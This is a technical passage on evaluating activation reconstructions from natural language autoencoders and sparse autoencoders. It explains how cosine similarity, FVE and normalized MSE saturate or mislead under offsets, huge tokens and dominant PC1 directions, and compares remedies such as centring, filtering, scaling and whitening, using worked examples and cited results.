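The original activation should get the maximum score. If it doesn't, there is a bug, often a wrong layer index or a rescaling step applied to only one of the two vectors.

The best available reconstruction is less certain to be good, since its quality is what the score is meant to measure. It can still count as better than a poisoned one that the same reconstructor produces from a description of another text. It belongs in the set because it has the kind of imperfections expected in practice.

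Blends with the mean fill the gap between these and the poisons, and their quality is known exactly. The error of a blend is (1 − t)(x − x̄), so if x̄ is the mean of the test activations,

FVE = 1 − (1 − t)²

This gives 0.99 for t = 0.9 and 0.75 for t = 0.5. One weakness of blends is that they fade all content equally, while real tools keep some of it and lose the rest. A score that compares only the directions of the centred vectors will rate even the faintest blend as perfect. Blending x with y instead of x̄ gives a second series, in which the wrong content gradually replaces the right content.

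### Matching good and bad cases

If the poisoned vectors are mostly longer than the good ones, a score can separate them by length and appear to detect content. Rescaling every reconstruction to the length of x, except those that test length itself, removes that cue.

Total squared error needs matching too. The mean's average squared error is the layer's variance, whereas an unrelated activation has twice that, because x and y both vary. To give every poison p the same error size s, move only part of the way from x towards it:

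x̂ = x + s (p − x) / ‖p − x‖

This usually changes the length again. Rotation fixes both quantities at once. Choose a vector u of length one at right angles to x, and an angle θ:

x̂ = cos θ · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · u

The rotation keeps the length the same, and the squared error is 2‖x‖²(1 − cos θ) for any choice of u. Stefan used rotations of this kind for some of the GPT-2 experiments. Cosine similarity is also cos θ for every poison, so neither it nor squared error can tell two poisons apart. An unmatched set is therefore worth keeping alongside the matched one. The unmatched set tests whether a score catches failures as they naturally occur, and the matched set tests whether the score responds to anything besides the size of the error.

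An easy way to find leftover cues is to try scores that ignore x, such as the length of x̂ or the number of words in the description. If one of these scores separates good reconstructions from poisoned ones, the set needs repair, unless the cue is itself the failure being tested.

The good and poisoned reconstructions should all come from the same layer, token positions and texts, ideally with one of each for every token. Otherwise, a few tokens with huge activations in only one group can determine the result of the comparison.

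The mean, covariance and principal components should come from documents outside the test set, so that the poisoned reconstructions contain no information from the test activations. Estimating them also takes many activations. With only 1,000 activations from a layer of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have a measured variance of zero, and "low-variance noise" would mostly fall in directions that the sample didn't cover.

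### Two poisons with equal error

This example changes the invented dominant-direction layer so that a third of the tokens have +30 along the fixed direction v, a third have −30 and a third have 0. As before, each token also has its own content, a vector of length 10. The mean is zero. For a token with no component along v, the activation x is just its content. If u is a unit vector orthogonal to both x and v, poison A is x + 10v and poison B is x + 10u.

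| | Poison A | Poison B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 | 100 |
| Length | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Cosine similarity with x | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Squared error along v | 100 | 0 |
| Squared error outside v | 0 | 100 |

The first three rows are identical for A and B, and so is the effect on FVE. Yet A leaves the token's content intact and misplaces it along v by a third of the distance between neighbouring groups, while B mixes in as much foreign content as the token had of its own.

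B is worse for someone who wants to know what the text was about. Which one harms the model's predictions more depends on what v does. If later blocks rely on v, as LLaMA2-7B relies on its massive entries, A could be more harmful. The set should therefore label the two poisons separately instead of ranking them in advance.

Errors like these can also arise without any added noise. Delisle and Tan construct an SAE that reconstructs an activation along v as the sum of two features, one on each side of v. Suppose each feature points 60° away from v and has the same length as the activation. If both features are missing, the reconstruction is zero and the whole error lies along v. If only one is missing, the activation, the remaining feature and the error form an equilateral triangle, so the squared error is the same. But three quarters of it is now orthogonal to v, and this part is content the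 activation never had.

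## Cosine similarity: why it saturates and how to correct it

Cosine similarity is the natural first score to run on the graded set because NLA training maximizes it. In a layer with a large common offset, the score is almost the same for every reconstruction. The ranking is usually still right, but the scores are hard to interpret, and rounding can erase the differences between them. Most corrections remove the offset, and each has its own flaw.

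### How an offset pushes every score towards 1

Write an activation as

x = x̄ + c

where x̄ is the common offset and c is the part specific to the token and its text. Suppose x has length one and the offset holds 99% of its squared length, so that ‖x̄‖² = 0.99 and ‖c‖² = 0.01. If the content is spread over thousands of dimensions, the specific parts of unrelated texts are nearly at right angles to each other. For simplicity, assume that they are also at right angles to the offset.

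An activation from another text is y = x̄ + c′. Its dot product with x is the squared length of the mean vector x̄, so the cosine is 0.99. The mean vector has the same dot product with x but is slightly shorter than y, so its cosine is 0.99/√0.99, or 0.995. A reconstruction might instead be x̄ + p, where p is a part of c that has half of c's squared length and is orthogonal to the rest of c. Its dot product with x is 0.995 and its length is √0.995, so its cosine is √0.995, or 0.9975.

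| Reconstruction | Cosine | Cosine rounded to bfloat16 | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another text's activation | 0.990 | 0.9883 | −1 |
| Layer mean | 0.995 | 0.9961 | 0 |
| Half of the variance recovered | 0.9975 | 0.9961 | 0.5 |
| Original activation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong text scores only 0.01 below the right answer, so the score is saturated, but it still ranks the two correctly.

The third column shows how easily that can go wrong. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, the numbers it can represent are 1/256 apart, and the highest are 0.9922, 0.9961 and 1, so 0.995 and 0.9975 both round to 0.9961. In this layer, all length-one reconstructions with an FVE between about −0.17 and 0.61 get this cosine, and those with a higher FVE get 1. Converting both vectors to 32-bit numbers before computing the dot product and the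 lengths fixes this. Storing the activations in bfloat16 is much less of a problem, because the rounding errors of thousands of entries mostly cancel and typically change the cosine by around a millionth.

An offset of 99% is extreme but plausible. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.981 between random tokens in layer 11 of XLNet. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average was above 0.99 between two first-position tokens and 0.62 between tokens in later positions. If a test set includes first positions, a constant vector will therefore score nearly perfectly on those tokens.

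Averaging activations over a text can also cause saturation. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of related words using activations averaged over all tokens. In GPT-type models, the cosine was about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because one token near the start had an activation large enough to dominate every average. The comparison was meaningful only with position 0 left out.

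### Within a layer, FVE is cosine on another scale

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) writes the NLA reward as −2(1 − cos), which is the negative squared error between the activation and its reconstruction when both are scaled to length one. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for one at right angles to the activation and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

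FVE follows in one more step. If all activations have length one, their average squared distance from the mean is 1 − ‖x̄‖², and ‖x̄‖² is the average cosine a of random pairs. With C for the average cosine between activations and their reconstructions,

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − C) / (1 − a)

Since a is fixed for a given layer and test set, FVE is a linear function of C. Both metrics therefore rank tools in the same order, and a difference too small to trust in one is also too small to trust in the other.

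FVE adds a meaningful scale. An average cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an FVE of 0.78 in a layer where a is 0.1, but to −1 where a is 0.9. The formula also helps interpret other people's results. The half-trained NLA mentioned at the start had an average cosine of 0.66 and an FVE of 0.04. If its developer rescaled all vectors to length one, random pairs at that layer must have an average cosine of about 0.29.

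The zero needs some care. An FVE of 0 is the score of the mean vector at its natural length, which is below one. If the scoring code rescales the reconstructions too, a tool that always returns the mean direction gets

FVE = −(1 − √a) / (1 + √a)

This is negligible when a is 0.99 but is −0.30 when a is 0.29. The half-trained NLA therefore beat a constant direction, which would have a cosine of 0.54, by more than its FVE of 0.04 suggests.

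Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the scale to compare models. They ran released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of the models those NLAs were trained for, and always took the mean and variance from the original model, so a given drop in FVE corresponds to the same drop in cosine for every version. However, an FVE of 0 no longer means "as good as guessing this model's own mean". They also measure how far fine-tuning shifts an activation by dividing the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original models' activations by the same variance. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the typical spread between neutral prompts, which is much easier to interpret than a cosine of 0.98.

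All of this holds only for vectors of equal length. On raw activations, the two scores can differ widely because cosine doesn't measure errors in length. In the layer with the 99% offset, a reconstruction with the right direction but twice the right length has a cosine of 1 and an FVE of −99.

Errors in length matter mainly when somebody puts the reconstruction back into the model. In one such experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled the reconstruction to the length of the activation it replaced. This is sensible, but it means the experiment could not reveal errors in length. If a tool does predict lengths, its evaluation should report the median and spread of ‖x̂‖/‖x‖ alongside the cosine.

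### Centred cosine

The direct remedy for an offset is to subtract it from both vectors:

centred cosine = cos(x − x̄, x̂ − x̄)

In the layer with the 99% offset, the centred cosine is 0 for another text's activation, 0.71 (√0.5) for the reconstruction that recovers half of the variance, and 1 for the original. The square of the centred cosine is the highest FVE that can be reached for that activation by rescaling x̂ − x̄, so centred cosines look better than the FVE they correspond to.

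Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, show how much subtracting the mean can lower cosine similarity. They clustered activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M and found that the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. For a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to about zero. They were studying whether separately trained SAEs learn the same directions, and they argue that any method that keeps its directions close to the mean will appear consistent, whatever it has learned. Likewise, a reconstruction tool whose outputs stay close to the mean gets a high raw cosine.

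Centring has become common practice, although it brings new problems. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre every metric they report, for the reasons given by Ethayarajh and by Timkey and van Schijndel.

Centred cosine is unstable for activations near the mean. Suppose a reconstruction has an error of length 0.02 at right angles to c. If c has its typical length of 0.1, the centred cosine is 0.98. If c happens to have length 0.01, the same error gives 0.45. A plain average counts both tokens equally, so tokens with little content of their own can pull it down. Adding up before dividing avoids this:

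pooled centred cosine = Σ (c · ĉ) / √(Σ‖c‖² · Σ‖ĉ‖²), with ĉ = x̂ − x̄

Centred cosine is undefined when the reconstruction equals the layer mean, because ĉ is then zero. Reconstructions close to the mean can have any centred cosine, and one that blends the mean with even a tiny fraction of the true activation gets a perfect score.

The reconstruction must also have the right length before the mean is subtracted, because centred cosine, unlike raw cosine, depends on length. In the same layer, a reconstruction with exactly the right direction that is 10% too long has a centred cosine of 0.74, because subtracting the mean leaves a tenth of the offset, which is as long as the content. At twice the right length, the centred cosine is 0.20. For NLAs, the safe order is to rescale all vectors to length one, compute the mean of the rescaled activations, and subtract that mean from every rescaled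 vector.

Finally, the result depends on which mean one subtracts. In the invented huge-token layer, subtracting the mean of all tokens raises the average cosine between two unrelated ordinary tokens from 0 to 0.5. Here centring adds a shared offset instead of removing one, which is another reason to compute the mean without the huge tokens.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the distances between Mistral-7B's representations of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, with the distances between those groups' answers to opinion surveys. The activations had a severe offset, with a mean about 95% as long as a typical activation. Subtracting the mean of all groups raised the correlation between the two sets of distances from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group that Robbani checked. Robbani interpreted the overall gain as an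 artefact of differences in scale between the types and did not adopt centring.

If a test set for reconstructions mixes code, chat and encyclopedia articles, each kind of text may have its own offset on top of the shared one. A tool that identifies only the kind of text will then have a centred cosine well above zero. Subtracting a separate mean for each kind shows how much of the score comes from identifying the kind of text.

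### Normalizing by a floor

Instead of changing the vectors, one can correct the score. Dingeto uses the formula

score = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they do not belong to. A tool whose output has nothing to do with the text gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

The formula does make raw cosines readable in the layer with the 99% offset. If a tool recovers half of the variance, its reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.99/√0.995, or 0.9925, with the wrong activations and 0.9975 with the right ones. The formula converts the 0.9975 to 0.67.

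The meaning of 0.67 is less clear, because it matches neither the FVE (0.5) nor the centred cosine (0.71). For a tool like this one in a layer with a strong offset, the score is about 2f/(1 + f), where f is the FVE, so FVEs of 0.25 and 0.75 give scores of 0.40 and 0.86. The floor depends on the tool as well as the layer, because it is computed partly from the tool's own reconstructions. Other floors would be just as defensible. With the average cosine of random activations (0.99) as the floor, the same reconstruction scores 0.75, and with the cosine of the mean vector (0.995), it scores 0.50, which matches the FVE. A floor-normalized score therefore means little without a description of how the floor was computed.

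Dingeto's numbers avoid most of this because the formula takes centred cosines as its input. On the released layer-20 NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the measured floor was −0.001, so normalizing changed almost nothing and the reported score of 0.84 is effectively a plain centred cosine. Its square is 0.71, which is reasonably close to the FVE of 0.752 on that NLA's model card, given that the test texts differed. Measuring the floor was still useful because a value near zero confirms that centring removed the offset.

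### Removing or flattening dominant directions

Subtracting the mean does not correct for a direction along which activations vary widely. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They averaged the activations of each of about 1,900 words over at least 200 sentences, then checked how well the cosines between these averages agreed with human similarity ratings.

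| Correction | Result | Where it failed or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Large gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still determined the cosine |
| Subtract the mean, then delete the top seven principal components | Generally effective | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide each dimension by its standard deviation | Best overall | Early layers of BERT |
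| Replace each entry with its rank within the vector | Gains in every layer of every model | Gains often smaller than with the two methods above |

The number of deleted components made a large difference. In RoBERTa, deleting only the first component worked better than deleting seven, while in GPT-2's last layer no number gave a significant improvement. Trying several numbers and reporting the best one can make a tool look better than it is, so the number should be chosen on separate data.

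Brzozowski and Chung object to dividing by standard deviations because it treats each coordinate axis as special, and they consider the axes of the residual stream arbitrary. That seems too strong for language models with massive activations, where the extreme values always appear in the same few coordinates. This consistency is probably why the method did so well in the comparison. The objection still has some merit, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies errors in dimensions that hardly vary. Also, agreement with human ratings of word similarity is only indirect evidence about reconstructions.

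More basically, the cosine can't detect errors along a direction that has been deleted. In the previous section's example of two poisons with equal error, removing the dominant direction v raises poison A's cosine to 1 and leaves poison B's at 0.71, even though the model may rely on v. Adler and colleagues found that their predictions of average activations improved when they left out the dominant dimensions, but this shows only that those dimensions are hard to predict from average attention, not that the model works without them. It is safer to report the cosine both with and without the dominant direction.

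### Rank among other activations

Retrieval uses only the order of the cosines, so their absolute scale doesn't matter. It ranks the true activation and several hundred others from the same layer by cosine similarity to the reconstruction. Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the true activation ranks in the top ten. With 500 candidates, random guessing would give 2%.

The offset raises the cosine of every candidate by about the same amount, so it barely affects their ranking. In the layer with the 99% offset, the reconstruction that recovers half of the variance has a cosine of 0.9975 with the true activation and 0.9925 with the others. If the content is spread evenly over Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions, the cosines with the others vary by only about 0.0001. The true activation therefore ranks first practically every time, although all 500 cosines would look identical on an ordinary chart.

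The drawback is that the test can be much too easy. If the content is spread evenly over D directions and the tool recovers a fraction f of the variance, the true activation stands out from the average wrong one by about

√(f · D) standard deviations

For f = 0.05 and D = 3,584, that is 13 standard deviations. A tool that has lost 95% of the variance would still almost always pick the right activation out of 500, so retrieval can saturate too. With D = 100, the same tool would reach only 2.2 standard deviations and often miss. Retrieval scores are therefore not comparable between layers with different participation ratios, or between candidate pools of different sizes. Harder candidates help, such as activations of the same token in other texts or of neighbouring tokens in the same text.

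Even a hard pool of real activations tests only whether the reconstruction belongs to the right text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* illustrates this limit with a task in which monitors ranked written accounts of a conversation using the NLA's explanation or its reconstructor. When the incorrect accounts described other conversations, monitors for Qwen2.5-7B closed 58 to 74% of the gap between an uninformed ranking and a perfect one. When the incorrect accounts were copies of the true account with one or two false claims, monitors that relied on the reconstructor closed about 18% of the gap. When the true account was then replaced with a paraphrase, these monitors no longer had a significant advantage.

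### One NLA on 28 layers

In June 2026, a developer who had reproduced the layer-20 NLA for Qwen2.5-7B compared cosine, Recall@10 among 500 activations, FVE and the error between vectors rescaled to length one. The developer ran the NLA without retraining on activations from all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. In the random baseline, the NLA described a vector of Gaussian noise and reconstructed an activation from that description. In the shuffled baseline, it reconstructed each activation from the description of a different text.

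All four scores were best at layer 20. From layer 10 to layer 25, the cosine stayed above 0.50, Recall@10 above 0.40 and FVE above zero. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the error between unit vectors is a function of their cosine, and so is FVE if its vectors also had length one. FVE is then positive only when the average cosine exceeds (1 + a)/2, which is at least 0.5 in any layer. Only Recall@10 adds separate evidence, and staying above 40% against a chance level of 2% is a strong result for a tool that was not trained on those layers.

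The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of score. Every layer beat the random baseline, which uses a description of noise, by a statistically significant margin, so with that baseline alone the NLA would seem to work throughout the model. But in layers 0, 1 and 27, the reconstruction from the right text's description was no better than the shuffled baseline, which uses another text's description. The random baseline is too weak a comparison, presumably because a description of noise does not produce a reconstruction in the region where real activations lie.

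The developer also rescaled the activations to the typical length at layer 20. This changed almost nothing, so a mismatch in length does not explain the failures. However, the failures do not prove that the descriptions were wrong, because the reconstructor learned to produce layer-20 activations and would turn even a correct description of a layer-27 activation into a vector suited to layer 20.

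## Fraction of variance explained and normalized MSE

On raw activations, FVE penalizes errors in length, which cosine similarity ignores, but researchers compute it in several ways, often under the same name. It also saturates, because a few tokens with huge activations or one dominant direction can keep the score near 1 even when the reconstructions lose much of what distinguishes one text from another.

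### Five formulas, one name

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and four test activations, (16, 1), (8, −1), (8, 1) and (8, −1), with mean (10, 0). One tool gets the first entry right but always returns 0 for the second. Another always adds 5 to the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. A third always returns the mean.

| Version | Score | Second entry lost | 5 added everywhere | Layer mean |
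|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²) | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Per-token average | 1 − mean of (‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²) | 0.84 | −2.92 | 0 |
| Per-dimension average | Pooled score of each dimension, then the mean | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Uncentred | 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x‖²) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Residual variance | 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x) | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |

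The pooled version is standard and corresponds to R² in ordinary statistics. Delisle and Tan apply it to raw activations, while Blasi Núñez and colleagues first scale the activations to a fixed length.

**The per-token average** divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, averages these ratios, and subtracts the result from 1. SAELens, a popular library for training SAEs, and SAEBench have both used it, so their numbers did not match pooled scores for the same SAEs. Some researchers consider it a bug because the result is not a fraction of any variance and the denominator can be close to zero. Suppose 99 tokens lie at squared distance 1 from the mean, one lies at 0.001, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.1 on every token. The pooled FVE is 0.90, but the per-token average is −0.10 because the token near the mean has a ratio of 100.

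In practice, the choice between pooled and per-token fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) often matters less. For one collection of SAEs, the two scores were roughly proportional within a layer, so they ranked the SAEs in much the same order. However, the ratio between them differed between layers 3 and 4, so a pooled score at one layer is not comparable with a per-token score at another.

The per-dimension average gives a dimension that hardly varies the same weight as one that holds nearly all the variance. It also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the space changes the score even though every distance stays the same.

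**The uncentred version** gives credit for the common offset, which is why even the layer mean scores 0.88.

**The residual-variance version** subtracts the average error before squaring, so it ignores any error that is the same for every token. A tool whose only error was leaving out the common offset would get a perfect score. This version is easy to use by accident because scikit-learn's `explained_variance_score` computes it. scikit-learn's `r2_score` does count constant errors, but by default it averages the scores for each dimension equally, and the `variance_weighted` option is needed to get the pooled FVE.

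### What "normalized MSE" means

The name "normalized MSE" leaves the divisor open, and two SAE papers with nearly the same training recipe fill it in differently.

Gao and colleagues divide the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so their normalized MSE is an FVU. Before computing it, they subtract from each activation the average of its own entries, then scale the result to length one. The subtraction removes only the part of the common offset that is equal in every dimension, whereas centring would remove the whole offset.

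In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE dictionary for four small language models whose typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. Their training loss divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, which puts the four models on one scale. For evaluation they use the centred, pooled FVE, where the shared dictionary reaches 0.80 on average and separate SAEs reach 0.83. They note that their layers contain no massive activations that could distort the result.

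The switch matters wherever a layer has an offset. If you pool the uncentred ratio over the test activations,

uncentred normalized MSE = FVU × (1 − offset share)

where the offset share is the mean's share of squared length. In the invented offset layer, that share is 90%. A tool that always returns the mean therefore has an uncentred normalized MSE of only 0.10, although its FVU is 1. The formula also lets a reader convert published numbers if the paper reports the offset share. For an average of per-token ratios, it is exact only when all activations have the same length.

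The baseline can be another SAE's reconstruction instead of a mean. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports ordinary FVE for its SAEs, but one experiment tests whether features from earlier tokens help to reconstruct the current activation. The R² in that experiment has the baseline SAE's error as its denominator, so it measures the share of that error that the earlier features remove. If the baseline SAE had an FVE of 0.80, an R² of 0.10 would mean an increase to only 0.82.

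### One huge token can set the score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens. Of these, 999 lie at squared distance 1 from the mean, and one huge token lies at squared distance 99,000. A tool reconstructs the huge token perfectly and returns the mean for all the others, so it has lost everything about 99.9% of the tokens. Its pooled FVE is

1 − 999 / 99,999 = 0.990

The per-token average is 0.001, because one token in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0. A tool that reconstructed the other 999 tokens perfectly but returned the mean for the huge token would have a pooled FVE of 0.010 and a per-token average of 0.999.

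Evaluation code often averages scores over batches of activations, which gives another answer. With batches of 100 and the same overall mean, nine batches score 0 and the one with the huge token scores 0.999, so the first tool gets 0.10. The arbitrary choice of batch size has changed the score by a factor of ten.

*Figuring Out Figure 1* (Simmons, 2026) explains a similarly puzzling result in psychology. A methods paper had used 15 labs' replications of one experiment to test how well a simple model predicted held-out participants. For each lab, it averaged R² over ten small groups, and one lab scored −0.881. Nearly all of that came from a single group of 11 people, most of whom had given the highest possible rating, so the group's own mean was very hard to beat as a prediction. When Simmons pooled the predictions before computing R², the lowest score of any lab was −0.151. For activations,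 the squared errors and the squared distances from the mean should likewise each be summed over the whole test set before dividing.

Pooling does nothing about the huge token, though. For that, one has to look at where the errors lie.

### Splitting the error along PC1

Huge tokens in a layer all point roughly the same way, so most of the variance they create lies along PC1. Delisle and Tan use this to split FVU in two. Let e = x − x̂ be the error, v the vector of length one along PC1, and e⊥ what remains of e without its component along v. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

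‖e‖² = (v · e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

The squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. Add up both over all tokens, divide the first total by the second, and write w₁ for PC1's share of the variance:

FVU = w₁ × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (content error)

Content error is the FVU of everything outside PC1. If a tool reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term is negligible and

content error ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

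At w₁ = 0.99 the factor is 100, so an FVE of 99.7% goes with a content error of 30%.

To measure this in practice, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, four features per dimension and 64 active features per token. They then scored the SAEs for nine of these models on 200,000 held-out tokens, averaging over three to five training runs per model. Errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. Six of the models show the pattern:

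| Model | FVE | Content error | Content error ÷ FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Across the nine models, the SAEs with the highest FVE also have the highest content error, so using FVE to decide which model's SAEs to trust would select the worst ones by content error.

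The problem is milder within one layer because the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is the same for every tool. FVE and content error therefore rank tools identically as long as all of them reconstruct PC1 well. When they don't, tiny errors along PC1 can outweigh large errors in the content. In the Qwen-2.5-7B layer, only 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1. A tool that reconstructs all the content but loses 0.1% of the variance along PC1 has an FVU of 0.0010, which is worse than the 0.0009 of a tool that reconstructs PC1 perfectly but loses 80% of the content.

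A content error of 33% is better than it may sound. As a baseline, Delisle and Tan represented each token by its 64 largest principal-component coefficients outside PC1. On the Qwen-2.5-7B layer, this left 47% of the content variance unexplained, compared with 32% for an SAE on the same tokens.

Content error is still a variance score, so tokens with very large activations can influence it too. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs' average squared error outside PC1 was about 21,000 on the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activation norms and about 1,200 on the others. The 1.9% therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the content error. For studying ordinary tokens, it is better to compute content error on them separately.

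### Rescoring released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also computed both errors for SAEs released by other groups. If the ratio of the two errors is close to 1, the FVE on that set of tokens fairly reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the content.

| Released SAEs | Content error ÷ FVU, median |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope | 1.02–1.05 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, normalized activations | 1.03 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, raw activations | 10.9 |
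| Pythia | 1.5 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 99 |
| Qwen Scope, without huge tokens, early and middle layers | about 1.03 |

The low ratios occur in setups that limit the influence of tokens with huge activations. Scoring for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leaves out start, end and padding tokens, which include many of the tokens with huge activations. OpenAI's SAEs work on activations normalized to length one, so these tokens count no more than any others. For the same GPT-2 SAE, switching from normalized to raw activations raises the ratio tenfold.

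Even a ratio of 2 can change how good a reconstruction looks. One Gemma Scope 2 SAE for a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B explains 88% of the variance but leaves 27% of the content unexplained.

Qwen Scope's developers dropped activations of extreme length during training, so their SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, an SAE with 50 active features has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than predicting the mean, and a content error of 178. The factor 1/(1 − w₁) overestimates this content error about twofold because the SAE also loses about half of the variance along PC1. Without the 0.8% of tokens whose activations are huge, the FVU is 0.24 and the content error is 0.25.

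FVE is more misleading at layer 18. The SAE with 50 active features has an FVE of 77% on all tokens and 67% without the huge ones, so including tokens it handles badly raises its score. Its content error gets worse when they are included, rising from 0.34 on ordinary tokens to 21 on all tokens. The SAE gets enough of the huge tokens' very large PC1 component right to raise the pooled FVE, but its errors outside PC1 on those tokens are far larger than all the content in the layer.

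### Filtering, scaling, removing PC1 or whitening

Each of the four common remedies can change only the score, or the tool's training as well. The two uses should be judged separately, because a step that makes a score more informative can make a tool worse.

Delisle and Tan tested all four as training steps on Qwen-2.5-7B, with 64 active features or 63 plus a stored PC1 coefficient. They undid the preprocessing before scoring, so the errors are comparable:

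| Training data | FVU, all tokens | Content error, all tokens | Content error, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0004 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Huge tokens filtered out | 0.32 | 253 | 0.34 |
| Scaled to length one | 0.0006 | 0.47 | not reported |
| PC1 removed, added back later | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Whitened | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Excluding huge tokens from the evaluation is the simplest way to correct the score. It leaves the units and axes alone, and it solves most of the problem in models where only the first token is huge. But even with tokens excluded when their activations were more than ten times the median length, the standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 98.6% despite a content error of 28%. Part of that gap may come from not refitting the mean and PC1 after filtering. Filtering the training data is riskier, because the resulting SAEs failed completely on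 huge tokens and, in this model, were also worse on ordinary ones. A filtered score should be reported with the share of tokens excluded, because an experiment that puts reconstructions back into the model may need those tokens too.

Scaling each activation to length one keeps every token but limits its influence. If 1.4% of the tokens have huge activations that point the same way, at right angles to the rest, they contribute only about 1.4% of the variance after scaling. This makes scaling a good default when evaluating tools that do not predict lengths, such as NLAs. It cannot limit the influence of a direction along which many ordinary tokens differ, and it hides errors in length. When used in training, it raised content error in Qwen-2.5-7B by nearly half, at least when measured on raw activations, and changed little in GPT-2.

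Reporting content error removes PC1 from the score and requires no retraining. Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from training by subtracting each activation's component along it, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the original component back to the output. On 200,000 test tokens, this reduced the content error for Qwen-2.5-7B from 33.0% to 21.8%, but the relative reduction was less than 5% in each of the other eight models. Standard SAEs use about 63 of their 64 active features to represent PC1 at huge tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they also use about 27 for PC1 at ordinary tokens, which probably explains why that model benefits most.

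An SAE trained this way needs to be scored by content error, because its FVE is almost meaningless. The combined output copies its PC1 component from the original activation, so even if the SAE returned nothing, the FVE would equal PC1's share of the variance, which is 99.89% in the Qwen-2.5-7B layer.

**Whitening** rescales the principal components so that each has the same variance. The squared error after full whitening equals the average FVU over all principal components, which is the per-dimension average with principal components in place of the original axes. Whitening stops PC1 from dominating the score, but it gives thousands of directions with hardly any variance, some of which may be noise, as much weight as the most important ones.

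Practical versions limit this effect by adding a constant to every component's variance before dividing by it. Delisle and Tan set the constant to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, which in Qwen-2.5-7B is about 300 times the average variance of the other components. Most of those components therefore keep their relative sizes, and whitening mainly shrinks PC1 by a factor of about 100 relative to them. This is close to removing PC1, and the two methods reduced content error by similar amounts, 39% for whitening and 38% for removal.

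Whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAEs, increasing FVU from 0.04% to 0.10%. About three quarters of the whitened SAEs' total error lies along PC1, where their training objective penalizes errors very little. The importance of this increase depends on how sensitive the model is to PC1. Here, the model's predictions were about as good with whitening as with PC1 removed. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, neither method changed content error by more than 2%. For most models, then, the choice of remedy affects the score much more than it affects the SAE.

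### PC1 does work in the model

One objection to content error is that it ignores an activation's position along PC1, which the model needs. Delisle and Tan tested this by setting every activation's position along PC1 to the average and measuring next-token loss. The loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same along a random direction changed the loss by about 0.01. A tool that gets PC1 wrong can therefore greatly worsen the model's predictions even when its content error is zero.

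But like the massive entries in LLaMA2-7B, PC1 can be essential to the model and still contain little information about the text. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text, and the loss returned nearly to normal. So in these models PC1 mostly reflects whether a token comes first. They also trained classifiers for sentiment, emotion and news topics on activations. Across eight models, removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With PC1 alone, accuracy was 38–40%, barely above the roughly 35% expected from random guessing.

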